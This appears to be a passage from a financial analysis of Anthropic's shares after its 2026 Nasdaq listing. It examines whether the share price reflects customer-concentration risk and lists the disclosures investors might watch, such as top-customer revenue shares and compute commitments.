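The first-day figure is from Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The next two are from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated summary of other outlets' reports. The last is from ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion. The shares closed that day at a record, up 8.3%, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026).

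The stock price cannot show whether investors are worried about customer concentration. The two-customer share had been public since September and the top-five share since October, so the first price on Nasdaq already reflected both, and nobody can compare prices from before and after the news.

The likely effect of losing a large customer is also small compared with the daily movements in the share price. An average top-five customer supplied about 4.2% of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic's value is proportional to its revenue, permanently losing such a customer would reduce its value by about 4.2%, or $63 billion at the offer price. The shares rose by more than that on 27 November, 30 November and 3 December, and no outlet linked any of these gains to news about a customer.

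Other factors also affected the share price. On 27 November the shares gained 10.98% while the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Subtracting the market's gain leaves 8.7 percentage points, but this adjustment is crude because a volatile stock usually moves more than the index, and ten days of trading are too few to measure how much more. Investors were also arguing about proposals to slow AI development. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 as well, which could push the price up further, as *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) points out. Funds that track the index have to buy its members' shares, regardless of their view of Anthropic's customers.

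A better test would need an unexpected disclosure. If Anthropic reported that a single customer had risen to 15% of revenue, and published nothing else that day, the change in its share price minus the change in similar companies' prices would give a rough estimate of how much investors cared about the concentration. But companies publish large customers' shares of revenue together with their total revenue and profit, so the effects would be hard to separate.

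### Disclosures to watch

The top-five share, which was 21% in the third quarter of 2026, is the most direct measure of concentration. Anthropic may not publish it every quarter, since the accounting rule on 10% customers applies to annual accounts. If the share has been falling and Anthropic stops publishing it, investors might reasonably suspect that it has risen.

The 10% threshold could hide a risk. At the third quarter's revenue pace, a customer could spend $6.7 billion a year, more than Anthropic's 2025 revenue, without reaching the threshold.

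Investors can also compare contracted revenue with the computing payments due within a year. In September Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue and $69.8 billion in such payments, a ratio of about 20%. The contracted revenue may take several years to arrive, so the share of the coming year's payments it covered was lower. A rising ratio would mean that customers were taking on more of the risk that Anthropic has accepted from its suppliers.

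Investors can use changes in short-term computing spending to judge how easily Anthropic could cut costs after losing a customer. A fall from $5.0 billion a quarter would probably raise the adjusted operating margin, which dropped from 19% to 15% over the summer, but it would also leave less spending that the company could stop at short notice. Investors will therefore need both the reports and any update on the share of the total commitment that Anthropic can cancel, which was about 20% in the draft.

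Rolfes wants to know how much of the capacity contracted for 2027 and 2028 is under construction, when it will have power, and what happens financially if it is late. A delay would reduce the risk of idle machines, but it could also force Anthropic to limit its customers' use or buy expensive replacement capacity.

Anthropic could also publish gross revenue retention alongside the 900% net figure and report discounts for particular buyers separately from general price cuts. If most of the third quarter's price reductions went to the five largest customers, their bargaining power is already reducing profit, even though none has left.
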